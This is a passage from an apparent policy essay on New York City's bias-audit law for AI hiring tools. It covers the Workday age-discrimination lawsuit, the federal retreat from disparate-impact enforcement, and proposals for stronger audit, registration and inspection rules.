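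Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of employers who had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In June 2026, according to Mills, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims then in dispute. She also held that California's discrimination law could apply to jobs elsewhere if the alleged discrimination came from Workday's operations in the state.

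None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. They matter because New York's law places no duty on vendors, even though a vendor has the records of many employers and each employer has only its own. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents it would not show an auditor. But more than three years after Mobley sued, the two sides were still arguing over which claims could proceed, and a model can change many times in that period.

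Courts can also consider whether a tool's scores are related to the job, which an impact ratio does not show. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for a screening test under US civil rights law has always been "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A tool with a ratio of 0.7 might do so, while a tool with a ratio of 1.0 might reject good applicants at random. Local Law 144 does not require an auditor to check whether a score is related to the job.

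The federal government has largely stopped helping applicants make such claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that harm a group whether or not anyone intended the harm. In 2026 the Justice Department issued its opinion and the EEOC withdrew its guidelines. Mills reports that in September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states jointly declared that the doctrine remained valid and that they would enforce it.

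This retreat weakens New York's law indirectly. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a bad audit matters only if somebody else acts on it, and the federal agency best placed to do so has withdrawn. Private plaintiffs, state officials and the city's Commission on Human Rights can still act. The audits can continue because the city's rule has its own formula for the impact ratio, although it cites the withdrawn guidelines as the model for its calculations.

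### Is a weak audit better than none?

The best argument for New York's law is that it produced evidence where there had been almost none. Without it, Gerchick and colleagues would have had few audits to study, and applicants would have known even less about the software that screened them. Some employers even published results that embarrassed them.

Some employers have also avoided these tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether this helped applicants. It may have if the tools were biased, but those employers presumably went back to having people read the applications, and no law requires them to publish impact ratios for their recruiters.

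Critics worry that a weak audit is worse than none because it makes an untested tool look tested. Employers know they have to ask questions about software that has no audit, but they may not realize this when a dashboard shows passing results based on test data. Sarah Bana observed about pymetrics that buyers tend to accept a vendor's claim of having been audited, which suggests that the danger is real.

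Nobody has shown whether Local Law 144 reduced or increased discrimination. That would require comparing who got hired before and after the law, or in New York versus similar cities, and the published audits don't contain that information. The figures still seem worth having, as long as no one treats their publication as proof that a hiring tool is fair.

### What a better law would require

A city could remove much of the uncertainty about why an employer has not published an audit by making every employer that uses hiring software register it, including employers that believe they are exempt. An exempt employer would state its reason, such as giving the software's score less weight than the interview, and the regulator could check a sample. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a similar rule for tools that the law covers, which would require employers to register a valid audit with the regulator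 before using the tool. Extending registration to exempt tools would add a little paperwork for employers, but it would show how many had used the exemption.

The regulator should also keep every audit in a public archive. Some employers and auditors replaced the 2023 audit with the 2024 one at the same web address, which erased the record of any change. A central archive would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours and made it obvious when an employer withdrew a bad result.

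An audit's calculations should match how the employer uses the tool, with results reported for each kind of job at the cutoff the employer applies. The audit should also show how much of the data is the employer's own. If an employer has too few applicants for this, the vendor could publish clearly labeled pooled results, along with the spread of results across jobs. This would work much better if the law also placed duties on vendors, as Europe's does.

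Auditors should have to publish the range of ratios that the missing data would allow. They could also compare selection rates for applicants who gave their race and those who didn't, which requires no new data. If 50% of the first group were selected and 20% of the second, readers would know to distrust the reported ratios.

The hardest question is what an employer should have to do about a bad result. A law could ban any tool with a ratio below 0.8, but that would penalize employers whose low ratios result from small samples, and it might push employers to adjust scores by race, which US law restricts. A ban would also invite the objection the Justice Department raised against the federal guidelines. A duty to investigate would avoid most of these problems. An employer with a low ratio would have to show that the score predicts job performance, explain why it found no fairer alternative,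 and publish a short account of what it changed.

These requirements would have little effect without inspections. An employer with a 1% chance of a $550,000 penalty would lose an average of $5,500 by ignoring the law, which may be less than an audit costs. If the regulator inspected 10% of employers, the average loss would be $55,000, and publishing an unflattering audit might be cheaper.
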